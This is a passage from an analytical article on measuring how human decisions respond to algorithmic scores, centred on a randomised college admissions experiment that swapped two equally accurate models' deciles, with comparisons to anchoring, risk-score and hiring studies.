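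Comparing all applicants shown the higher score with all those shown the lower one is valid here because each model had an equal chance of supplying the displayed score. The college admitted 51 of the 300 shown the higher score and 39 of the 300 shown the lower one. If it had used Model 1's score for 80 per cent of applicants, most of those shown the higher score would have come from the first stratum. Applicants in that stratum were less likely to get in with either score, so the comparison would have understated how much the higher score helped.

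A sensitivity of 4 points is the change in one applicant's chances when other applicants' scores stay as they are. It doesn't mean that the college would admit 24 more people if it showed the higher score for all 600. A college with a fixed number of places couldn't admit more people, and each applicant would be competing with others whose scores had also risen.

Algorithmic sensitivity also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Weight of advice adjusts for the distance between the advice and the first estimate, but algorithmic sensitivity has no similar adjustment. An effect of 4 points suggests a stronger response if the scores typically differ by one decile than if they differ by four. Researchers can address this by reporting sensitivity separately for each size of gap, as Lee and colleagues do.

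### From "reliance" to "sensitivity"

The first version of the paper by Lee and colleagues, from January 2026, called the same quantity "algorithmic reliance". It described a positive value as over-reliance and a negative one as algorithm aversion. The revised version keeps the calculation but calls the quantity "algorithmic sensitivity" and no longer labels a positive value over-reliance.

The new name is better because the old labels implied a judgement that the measurement couldn't support. An experiment can show that a higher score raises an applicant's chances by 4 points. Calling this over-reliance also requires saying how large the effect should have been. The first version in effect assumed it should have been zero, but the experiment doesn't show whether a careful officer would respond to the score at all.

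The old name was also easy to confuse with Guo and colleagues' reliance level, which depends on the person's own judgement and is too high only when judged by expected payoff. Someone can over-rely in their sense and still have an algorithmic sensitivity of zero, for example by always accepting the advice of two models that always agree.

### What a sensitivity of zero can mean

The simplest explanation for a sensitivity of zero is that officers ignore the score. Lee and colleagues give another in their revised version. Officers may give the score a good deal of weight but treat modest differences as unimportant, so that a 6 and a 7 both mean "fairly promising". Either explanation would produce the same result in the experiment.

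The difference matters if the college later changes how it uses the model. Officers who ignore the score would probably make the same decisions without it, but those who discount only small differences might decide quite differently if the score disappeared or a new model moved someone from a 7 to a 2. A researcher could look for an effect among applicants whose two scores are far apart, though there are usually few of them, or could withhold the score from some files at random.

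Opposite responses can also cancel out. Suppose one officer is 10 percentage points more likely to admit an applicant after seeing the higher score, while a colleague who suspects that the model favours polished applicants is 10 percentage points less likely to. If they read equal numbers of files, the average effect is zero, even though the score affects both of them. A researcher could estimate each officer's sensitivity separately if scores were randomly assigned to the files within that officer's pile, but each estimate would be less precise because it would rest on fewer files.

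A score can also change an officer's opinion without changing the decision. If a higher score raises an officer's rating of an applicant from 3 out of 10 to 4, and admission requires an 8, the officer rejects the applicant either way. Weight of advice would measure the change in rating if the officer had recorded both ratings, but algorithmic sensitivity measures only changes in the decision. Low sensitivity is therefore partly to be expected at a college that rejects most applicants.

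Cut-offs can produce a similar result. An officer who reads only the score and admits everyone with a 7 or more depends on the score completely. But if the two models disagree about 600 applicants, and only 60 of them have one score below 7 and the other at 7 or above, the measured sensitivity is only 60/600, or 0.10. Lee and colleagues say that the university they studied didn't use the score as a threshold at any stage, so this explanation is unlikely to apply there.

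Finally, an estimate near zero may be too imprecise to be informative. In the example with 600 disagreements, the estimate was 4 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one. The college would need more than 19,000 applicants in the disagreement set to narrow the interval to one point either side at the same admission rates.

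Lee and colleagues found an average effect close to zero. If time pressure had made officers anchor strongly on the displayed score, or if officers had simply deferred to it, higher scores should have led to more admissions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the result counts against both possibilities but doesn't show what the officers were doing instead.

### The offloading score

Another recent measure asks how much work a person hands over to an AI tool. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, compare the number of steps someone took with the tool (n) to the number they would probably have needed without it (m):

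Offloading score = (m − n) / m

If a programmer finishes a task in 60 steps and would have needed 100 without the tool, the score is 0.4.

The researchers infer the 100 steps from a record of the programmer's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Software turns the record into a list of steps, and a language model, GPT-5.2, then replaces each step that involved AI with the steps an average person would have taken unaided. Human raters found more than 85 per cent of a sample of these invented steps plausible.

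To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when they are short of time, so a good measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. That group averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the four-hour group. Cruder measures, such as the share of the final code that came from AI, showed no statistically significant difference between the groups.

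Calculating the offloading score doesn't require a right answer, because the formula doesn't include the program's quality. But deciding that someone has offloaded too much requires a standard, and Padmakumar and colleagues chose how well the developers understood their own programs, which they tested with ten questions. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to understand their programs slightly less well, with a correlation of −0.15.

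The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well. This figure deserves caution because the researchers identified those people from the results, and removing the points that fit a trend least usually makes it look stronger. The group may still be distinctive. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build themselves, and the researchers suggest that they were using it to learn.

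The offloading score and algorithmic sensitivity both compare what a person did with what they would have done in other circumstances. For the offloading score, researchers use a language model to estimate what the person would have done without the tool. For algorithmic sensitivity, they use randomisation to compare people who saw one model's score with a similar group who saw another's. The second comparison rests on fewer assumptions but requires an experiment, whereas researchers can calculate an offloading score from a recording of one person's work.

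The offloading score and the sensitivity can also give opposite results. An admissions officer who glances at a decile and lets it settle the close cases may save hardly any steps, so the offloading score would be low and the sensitivity high. Another officer might offload a lot of work by having software summarise every transcript but ignore the decile, so swapping the models wouldn't change any decisions.

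### Two reviewers and 1,000 cases

Algorithmic sensitivity doesn't need a right answer, but it is easiest to compare with accuracy-based tests when there is one. Suppose two models each give a yes-or-no recommendation on 1,000 cases:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 700 |
| Only Model 1 right | 100 |
| Only Model 2 right | 100 |
| Both models wrong | 100 |

Each model is right 800 times, so both are 80 per cent accurate. They give opposite recommendations in the 200 cases where only one of them is right.

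One reviewer copies every recommendation on the screen. Another ignores the recommendations and is also right 80 per cent of the time, with the same error rate in each of the four groups of cases. The table compares the two reviewers.

| | Reviewer who copies | Reviewer who ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Model 1's recommendation is on the screen | 800 | 800 |
| Right when Model 2's recommendation is on the screen | 800 | 800 |
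| Matches Model 1 when it is wrong | 200 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Decisions that change if the organisation swaps the models | 200 | 0 |
| Algorithmic sensitivity in the disagreement set | 1 | 0 |

Both reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time, before and after the change of models, so an organisation that checked only overall accuracy couldn't tell them apart.

The traditional over-reliance rate does distinguish the two reviewers, since the one who copies Model 1 accepts its wrong advice every time. But it also gives the other reviewer, who never looks at the advice, a rate of 20 per cent, because their own mistakes happen to match Model 1's in 40 cases. A measure that uses the reviewer's first decision would exclude those cases and correctly show that this reviewer never gave up a right answer for wrong advice.

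Even so, none of these tests identifies the 200 decisions that depend on the choice of model. With Model 1 in use, the copying reviewer gets 100 of them right and 100 wrong. The traditional test counts the 100 right ones as appropriate reliance, although Model 2 would have led to the wrong decision each time. It counts the 100 wrong ones as over-reliance, but groups them with another 100 mistakes that the reviewer would have made with either model.

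Guo and colleagues' framework could give the copying reviewer a perfect result. Suppose the reviewer would be right only 70 per cent of the time without a model, and nothing in the files shows when their own judgement is better than the model's. Copying every recommendation then gives the highest expected payoff, so Guo and colleagues would correctly find no loss of accuracy to explain. The 200 people whose outcomes depend on the choice of model would still have reason to ask why the organisation chose that one.

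A researcher with the right answers and both models' recommendations could find these cases by comparing the reviewer's decisions under each model. But that comparison is already a test of sensitivity. The right answers then show which model led to the mistake in each case.

### What algorithmic sensitivity misses

The copying reviewer also makes 100 mistakes that algorithmic sensitivity can't detect, because both models make them too. Suppose both models underrate applicants from small rural schools, which had few applicants in the training data. If both give such an applicant a 3 when a fairer model would give a 6, an officer who follows the score will reject the applicant whichever model the college uses. The applicant isn't in the disagreement set, so the case doesn't affect the estimate.

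The same is true when the models disagree but are both too low. If one gives the applicant a 2 and the other a 3, the experiment can show whether that difference matters, but not what a 6 would have done. A college could add a third model built to correct the suspected bias and see whether its scores changed decisions. However, the difference between the scores would no longer be arbitrary, and the college would need evidence that the third model was fairer.

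Algorithmic sensitivity also can't detect a poor choice of what to predict. Two models of past admissions might rank an applicant similarly because officers used to favour children of former students. Neither model can show whether the college should continue this preference. Replacing one model with the other would change few decisions, but the low sensitivity would not help applicants whom the old practice kept out. Lee and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their results do not show whether the models' predictions are fair or whether colleges should use such tools.

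The test also doesn't measure how having a score, rather than none, affects decisions. Officers might read every file less carefully because they assume the model would have flagged anything important. This could make all their decisions worse, even if no decision depended on which of the two models the college used. To test for this effect, the college could randomly assign each file to have no score, Model 1's score or Model 2's score. Comparing decisions with and without scores would show whether having a score changed them, and comparing decisions made with each model's score within the disagreement set would still give the sensitivity. To find out whether decisions had become worse, the college would need to define a good decision.

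## The college admissions experiment

Lee and colleagues measured algorithmic sensitivity on real applications at a US university that admitted about one applicant in 18. Showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The result is strong evidence against heavy dependence on the score, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

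### What the score was for

The university is highly selective and focuses on engineering. Its admissions office used to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools by SAT or ACT score, and staff read the top pool first. According to the 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues on an earlier model, the top pool held 57 per cent of applicants in 2019–20 and 83 per cent of those the university admitted. Then the pandemic closed test centres and the university made test scores optional. Only about two-thirds of applicants sent scores in the years that followed, so the office could no longer sort everyone this way.

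The replacement was a decile score, which officers could use to decide which applications to read first. People still read every file, and the office hoped the scores would keep them from overlooking strong applicants. In the 2023 paper, a top pool chosen by the earlier model contained 91.9 per cent of the applicants who were admitted, compared with 82.5 per cent for an SAT-based pool of the same size.

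The 2023 paper also advised against showing officers each applicant's probability of admission. In a pool with a 90 per cent admission rate, nine of every ten applicants might be certain to get in and the other certain not to, so the pool's rate may not match any one applicant's chance. Someone in the tenth decile isn't necessarily a stronger applicant than someone in the ninth. Officers who accepted this would have good reason to disregard a difference of one decile.

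A score used to order the files can affect an applicant's chances even if it never changes an officer's opinion of them. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff at the university add good candidates to the class as they read, so the places may run out before they reach equally good candidates further down the pile. To see how much a place near the top depended on chance, the researchers retrained a model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same records. Only 9 per cent of applicants landed in the top fifth almost every time, so more than half of any one model's top fifth were people whom another version might well have left out.

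That study assumed that reading order affects admission but couldn't measure how much. The experiment tests this indirectly. If officers read files in order of the displayed scores, its estimate includes both any advantage from being read early and any effect of the score on the officer's opinion.

### Two models from different years

Both models were gradient-boosted decision trees. This kind of model combines many small trees, each a set of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Both models used the same information from the application form, including grades, courses, essays, activities, intended major, race and whether a parent had attended the university. Lee and colleagues left out SAT and ACT scores to match the test-optional policy.

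The models differed only in their training records. Model 1 learned from applicants in the 2020–21 regular round, and Model 2 learned from the 2019–20 and 2020–21 regular rounds together. The researchers then tested both on applicants who weren't in the training data:

| Test applicants | Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 regular round | AUROC | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| 2020–21 regular round | Average precision | 32.5 | 34.5 |
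| 2021–22 early round | AUROC | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| 2021–22 early round | Average precision | 52.1 | 54.9 |

Average precision is high when the university admitted most of the people a model ranks near the top. It also tends to rise with the overall admission rate, so the figures for the two rounds aren't comparable.

Model 2 did slightly better on every measure. Lee and colleagues still considered the models equally defensible, because Model 2's older records came from before the test-optional policy and might have made it less accurate for the coming year. That was a reasonable judgement at the time, although Model 2 also did better on the early-round applicants, who were already from the coming year.

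The two models gave the same average score, 5.48, but assigned different deciles to 73.2 per cent of applicants. The average gap was 1.49 deciles across all applicants and about two deciles among those whose deciles differed. Differences were most common in the middle of the scale and rarest at the top and bottom.

### The random display and its ethics

The experiment covered all 19,545 applications in the 2022 regular round. For each one, the researchers calculated both scores in advance and chose at random which to display. Officers saw Model 1's score on 9,765 applications and Model 2's on 9,780, and didn't know which model a score came from. The two groups of applicants were similar; for example, 17.1 per cent of the Model 1 group and 16.5 per cent of the Model 2 group would be first-generation college students.

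The experiment displayed the lower score for half of the applicants on whom the two models disagreed, in a process that could shape their careers. Lee and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither model was clearly better, so nobody received a score that the researchers knew to be inferior. They add that no score could automatically advance or eliminate an applicant at any stage.

The first argument is stronger. If the university had used Model 1 for everyone, officers would have seen the lower of the two scores for 7,139 applicants, compared with 7,166 under Model 2. The experiment displayed the lower score for about the same number of people, and gave each applicant an even chance of having the higher one shown. Under the second argument, harm would be limited but still possible, because the researchers didn't yet know whether officers would respond to the scores. The university's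 admissions leaders wanted to find that out and helped design the study.

### The main result

The university admitted 5.44 per cent of all applicants. The table covers the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores.

| | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error | p-value |
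|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Model 2 scored higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | +0.42 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The p-value of 0.21 means that if the displayed score made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in five.

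The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. This is wide relative to the admission rate, which was about 4 per cent when officers saw the lower score. A rise of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The data are hard to reconcile with a higher score raising the rate from 4 to 6 per cent, but they are compatible with a rise from 4 to 5, which would matter to an applicant.

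A study with this standard error has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.9 points. It could easily miss a smaller effect, even with almost 20,000 applications. Lee and colleagues are therefore accurate when they report "little evidence" of an effect, but their statement that decisions were "largely invariant" to the choice of score is a little stronger than the interval supports.

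The other 5,240 applicants had the same decile from both models, so the random choice of model couldn't change what officers saw. As expected, their admission rates barely depended on which model supplied the score (a difference of 0.34 points, p = 0.67). By subtraction, the university admitted about 9 per cent of them, and they made up over 40 per cent of everyone it admitted. The experiment can't show what a different score would have done for any of these applicants.

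### Larger gaps between the scores

If officers deferred to the number on the screen, a gap of five deciles should affect decisions more than a gap of one. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for each size and direction of gap.

The published table has the wrong signs in the rows where Model 1 scored higher. For a gap of three deciles, for instance, the university admitted 5.3 per cent of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 1.6 per cent when they saw the lower one, but the table gives the effect as −3.7 percentage points instead of +3.7. The totals are correct. The table below corrects the signs and adds a combined estimate for each gap, weighted by the number of applicants.

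| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Effect where Model 1 scored higher (points) | Effect where Model 2 scored higher (points) | Combined effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 (p = 0.001) | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 (p = 0.023) | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 (p = 0.013) | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 |

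Three of the 12 separate estimates are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. With the signs corrected, two favour the higher score and one favours the lower. Lee and colleagues argue that the effects follow no consistent pattern as the gap grows, and correcting the signs doesn't change that. The combined effect rises to 2.4 points at a gap of three deciles, falls almost to zero at four and turns sharply negative at five. It is hard to think of a way of reading scores that would produce these results.

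The larger gaps also involve very few admissions. At a gap of five deciles, the published rates work out to one admission among the 230 applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 11 among the 232 whose officers saw the lower one. A few different decisions would have changed the estimate a lot.

Still, chance would produce three or more significant results out of 12 only about one time in 50. At a gap of three deciles, the rates work out to 43 admissions with the higher score shown and 18 with the lower, and the effects at two and three deciles are positive whichever model scored higher. Picking out those rows after seeing the results would prove little, because some rows will always look striking, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment and name the gaps of interest beforehand.

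### Applicants with high scores

Most disagreements concern applicants in the middle deciles, who are rarely admitted, so their low admission rates could be hiding an effect. To check, Lee and colleagues looked separately at the 3,561 applicants in the disagreement set who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

The paper reports an average effect of −0.005, or half a percentage point in favour of the lower score, but its figures don't support this. The printed rows average about +0.003, and the signs are again reversed in the rows where Model 1 scored higher. Correcting those signs gives an average of about +0.005, so the minus sign in the reported average is probably a mistake.

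With the signs corrected, the two significant estimates in this group both favour the higher score, by 6.5 points at a gap of three deciles and 9.3 points at a gap of four. The paper describes them as pointing in opposite directions. Neither is strong evidence, because the p-values are 0.042 and 0.046 and the two rows cover fewer than 400 applicants between them. There is also about a one in 12 probability that chance would produce at least two significant results among the ten rows with any admissions.

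The overall effect for high scorers is still indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of about one percentage point and an interval from roughly −1.4 to +2.4 points. About 9 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so the upper end would again raise their admission rate by about a quarter. Lee and colleagues say the result holds where an effect would be easiest to detect. The check makes it less likely that low admission rates were hiding a large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one any better than the full sample can.

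### Differences between groups of applicants

Model 2's scores were on average 0.48 deciles higher than Model 1's for under-represented minority applicants, a category that includes Black, Latino and Native American applicants. They were 0.51 deciles higher for first-generation applicants. The differences for the other groups Lee and colleagues examined were small.

They suggest that admission patterns for these two groups vary more from year to year as the university's priorities change, so adding the 2019–20 records affected the groups' scores more. If so, part of the disagreement reflects a real difference between two years of decisions, and an officer who responded to that part would be responding to the university's earlier priorities, not to noise.

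For most applicants, though, this was a small part of the disagreement between the models. Among under-represented minority applicants, the gap between the two scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 deciles, nearly four times the group's average gap. Across the whole pool, minority status accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap. Other changes between the two years could account for more of it. Lee and colleagues note that training several models on random subsets of the same records would isolate the noise.

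They also estimated the effect of the higher score within each group:

| Group | Applicants with different scores | Effect of the higher score (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minority | 1,740 | +1.56 | 1.24 |
| Other applicants | 12,565 | +0.25 | 0.34 |
| First-generation | 2,342 | +0.52 | 0.88 |
| Not first-generation | 11,963 | +0.40 | 0.36 |
| Female | 4,210 | +0.02 | 0.72 |
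| Male | 10,095 | +0.57 | 0.36 |
| International | 3,540 | +0.13 | 0.32 |
| Domestic | 10,765 | +0.49 | 0.43 |

None of the eight effects is statistically significant. All are positive, but each pair of rows divides the same 14,305 people in a different way, so they aren't eight separate pieces of evidence.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the random display did no systematic harm to any group they examined. This is less certain than it sounds for under-represented minority applicants, because the interval for the effect on them runs from about −0.9 to +4.0 points. Model 2 tended to give these applicants the higher score, so if the true effect were near the top of that range, displaying Model 1's score would have kept some of them from being admitted.

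### Two explanations of the result

Lee and colleagues suggest that officers either ignored the scores or used them as a rough guide and discounted small differences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every application had a score and the researchers observed only the final decision. They estimated the effect of displaying a score, whether or not anyone read it.

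An officer who discounts small differences in the score should still respond to a large one, such as an 8 instead of a 4. For gaps of four to six deciles combined, the estimated effect is −0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.8. This fits better with officers ignoring the score, but the estimate rests on fewer than 1,800 applicants, and the positive result at three deciles is evidence against it.

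Lee and colleagues describe professional discretion as a buffer that kept the models' disagreements from affecting applicants. This fits officers who used the scores as a rough guide, since officers who ignored them would have had nothing to buffer. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the scores had so little effect because officers could consult essays and letters, the university presented the scores as a rough guide, and the staff were experienced and accountable for their decisions. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary any of these conditions. A university could test whether the presentation mattered, for example, by describing the same score to some officers as a recommendation and to others as an aid to sorting.

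A trial that withheld the score from some applications would help separate the two explanations. In a 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues called for a randomised trial of the model's full effect on admissions. The experiment with two models answers only part of that question.

### Competition for places

The estimate is for a change in only one applicant's score, but applicants compete for places. Dong, Garg and Dean point out in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2023) that selective programmes don't decide on each applicant independently. In their example, admitting one cellist lowers the other cellists' chances because the orchestra needs other instruments too.

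Competition for places is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. If applicants with higher scores had taken places from those with lower ones, the difference between the two groups would have grown. But competition does limit how well the estimate can predict the effect of moving the whole university from Model 1 to Model 2, because that would change the scores of thousands of competing applicants at once.

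### How far the result applies

Lee and colleagues warn that officers elsewhere may respond differently, because the evidence comes from experienced staff at one university in one year. They expect that a score could matter more where reviewers have less expertise or discretion, or where the organisation ties decisions more closely to the model's output.

Some universities now use AI differently. At Caltech, an AI voice interviews applicants about research projects they have submitted, and faculty and admissions officers review the recordings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). This software helps produce evidence for people to judge, whereas the decile summarised an application that officers already had. At Virginia Tech, another reader is brought in when the human and AI essay scores differ widely, so a different model could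 change which applicants get that extra reading, even if no officer ever deferred to its score.

Juan Espinoza, who manages enrolment at Virginia Tech, told the Los Angeles Times that people get tired and have bad days but "the AI is consistent". A model can be perfectly consistent in this sense and still give different results from an equally accurate one, as the two models in the experiment often did.

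The university couldn't use the same models today because both took account of race, which the US Supreme Court effectively barred in college admissions in June 2023. When Lee and colleagues removed race from their model in their 2024 study, the share of applicants who landed in the top fifth almost every time fell from 9 to 5 per cent. Equally defensible models would therefore probably differ more often on who belongs at the top than they did in 2022.

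## Other evidence that decisions follow the number shown

Admissions officers made nearly the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw. Researchers who changed the number in other ways have mostly found larger effects, sometimes even when people knew the number was meaningless. They used random or altered numbers, compared people on either side of a cut-off, used a software fault, or deliberately biased the recommendations. None of them swapped the scores of two equally accurate models.

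### Random and altered numbers

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, asked junior lawyers to sentence a fictional woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The lawyers read the case file and the relevant parts of the penal code, then rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that the demand was always three or nine months on probation. Each lawyer wrote the number down before choosing a sentence.

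Lawyers who rolled the higher number gave longer sentences. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) puts the averages at about eight months and five months, so raising a meaningless demand by six months lengthened the average sentence by about three. Yet 79 per cent of the lawyers said the demand wasn't relevant to their decision, according to Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006). This is another reason to doubt a judge who says, as the trial judge did in the Loomis case, that a score made no difference.

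In another experiment in the series, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience sentenced the same woman. They didn't roll dice, but their instructions made clear that the demand was a random number. They too gave longer sentences after the higher demand.

Psychologists often express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) gives a *d* of 0.71 for the 39 judges and prosecutors and 0.80 for the 52 junior lawyers who rolled dice. The second figure is imprecise because the group was so small, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.4.

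The dice experiment seems to have no published direct replication, so the best check on it comes from similar work. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The average effect (*d*) of high versus low anchors was 0.91, or 0.62 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. For anchors with no legal relevance to the case, the average was 0.72 before correction.

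Evidence from outside the law gives less support to the dice result. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports a large average effect for anchoring in general but a smaller effect, or none, for random numbers. Numbers that seem meaningful clearly influence legal judgments, but it is less certain that dice would do so in a larger experiment.

Vaccaro (2019), in *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making*, tested how people use COMPAS risk scores when they predict reoffending, and developed the work into an article with Jim Waldo. Participants read a short description of a defendant, including the number of past crimes, with the score underneath. When Vaccaro and Waldo changed the scores but kept the descriptions the same, participants' predictions moved towards the scores they saw.

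This experiment is close to a test of algorithmic sensitivity, but its participants were laypeople who had only a paragraph to go on and whose answers affected nobody. An experimenter can also set an altered score at any level, including one that no reasonable model would give that defendant. The experiment shows that a score can raise or lower predictions, but not how often a realistic change of model would do so.

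### Either side of a cut-off

Risk tools often group scores into categories. COMPAS, for example, labels deciles 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Defendants just above and just below a boundary may have almost the same record, so if judges treat them very differently, the label is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Suppose the share of defendants whom judges detain normally rises by two percentage points with each extra point of risk, but by nine at the boundary between the "low" and "medium" labels. The extra point of risk accounts for two of those nine percentage points, so the label accounts for about seven.

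This comparison is the closest thing in court records to swapping one model for another. A model retrained on slightly different data could easily move a defendant's score from a 4 to a 5, and the comparison estimates how much that change would harm the defendant.

Bo Cowgill made the comparison with COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) summarises the evidence from Broward as showing that judges penalised Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for crossing into a higher risk category. If so, a model whose arbitrary errors fell equally on both groups would still harm Black defendants more.

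The design applies only to people near a boundary, and judges might respond differently to a larger jump, such as from 2 to 8. The comparison would also be invalid if someone adjusted borderline defendants' answers to keep them in the lower band, because the people on the two sides would no longer be alike. The design can also miss the score's influence altogether, because a judge who ignores the labels but follows the number closely would become steadily harsher as scores rose, with no jump at the boundary.

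What the researcher measures on each side of the line also matters. Perdomo and colleagues used the same design to study scores that warn Wisconsin schools which pupils are at risk. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) report in *Discretion in the Loop* that the effects on pupils' success were small, and hard to explain because data on what schools did next were missing. Teachers may have ignored the warnings, or acted on them without helping the pupils much. The scores would have influenced decisions only in the second case.

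### A score that was wrong by accident

When Allegheny County introduced its child-protection tool, a software fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so call screeners sometimes saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared how screeners had responded to correct and incorrect ones.

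Screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments once they had access to it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova call decisions to override wrong scores "corrective overrides".

This is encouraging, but the wrong scores could still have done harm. Suppose screeners would investigate 40 per cent of a group of families with no score, 70 per cent with a correct high score, and 55 per cent with a mistaken high score. They partly resist the mistaken scores, but those scores still lead them to investigate 15 more families in every hundred than they would with no score. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know what screeners would have done with the correct score or with none.

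The fault also didn't affect families at random. Some kinds of record may have been more prone to it, and screeners may treat families with those records differently whatever the score. The "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from accurate inputs, and it can still be wrong about a child's safety.

Screeners can probably catch a software fault more easily than arbitrary variation between models. A faulty score can conflict with facts the screener knows, such as earlier reports. But two sound models can give the same family different scores when nothing in the file favours either, so screeners who are good at spotting faults might still follow whichever score they see.

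### Recommendations biased on purpose

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job with help from a simulated AI system. The candidates' names and the groups they belonged to suggested their race, and the experimenters controlled the quality of the CVs. Some participants saw no recommendations, some saw neutral ones, and others saw ones that favoured candidates of a particular race.

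Participants chose candidates of different races at about the same rate when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured it, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them.

The 90 per cent figure is a maximum, not an average, and the design made the recommendations unusually likely to influence decisions. When two candidates are equally qualified, an employer has little else to decide by and can follow a recommendation without hiring someone less qualified. Participants also weren't hiring real people. A recruiter who has interviewed both candidates, and will have to work with one of them, might pay less attention to the software.

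Recruiters often have to choose between good candidates who are closely matched. A recommendation could decide many of these cases even if it never persuaded a recruiter to choose someone who was plainly worse. Those decisions would pass a test based on accuracy, because either candidate could do the job.

### Showing a score or withholding it

Many of the best-known field studies compare decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, so they can't show whether a different score would have changed the decision about the same person.

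In the Utah trial, judges released more defendants without cash bail when they saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment. Counts published by Imai and colleagues make it possible to see where the increase came from:

| Tool's recommendation | Released when judge didn't see it | Released when judge saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| Anything stricter | 15% | 16% | +1 point |

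Nearly all of the increase came from cases where the tool recommended release. When it recommended something stricter, showing the recommendation made little difference, perhaps because the judges were already strict. They imposed tougher conditions on most defendants the tool recommended releasing, even when they could see its advice.

The table's two rows describe different defendants, so it doesn't show that changing a defendant's recommendation from strict to lenient would raise the chance of release by seven or eight points. Nobody in the trial had an equal chance of receiving either recommendation. Defendants in the bottom row had higher risk scores, and judges might have ignored a lenient recommendation for them.

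In an earlier trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found that showing the Public Safety Assessment to a judge had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed the same trial and found that the assessment's recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. The judge could still have responded to the score, because opposite responses to high and low scores could cancel out.

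Judges in Virginia receive risk scores at sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2022) found that after the state introduced the scores, sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk partly because of their age. This leniency was not necessarily a mistake, since the judges may have thought young people less to blame.

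In the Virginia study, sentences moved in different directions for people with different scores, which is better evidence that judges followed the number than a simple comparison of averages would be. Stevenson and Doleac could show that introducing the tool changed how judges treated each kind of defendant. But high and low scorers also differ in their records, so the study couldn't show how a particular defendant would have fared if an equally accurate tool had given them a different score.

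### Repeated exposure

People may respond to a score differently after a year of using it than on the first day. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and Green and Chen report a similar decline among bail judges in Kentucky. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

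Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares outcomes for people such as patients at the same point in time. The following figures are invented:

| Doctor's experience with the tool | Patients with a good outcome, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 70 |
| Has it today for the first time | 78 |
| Has had it for every patient, including today's | 74 |
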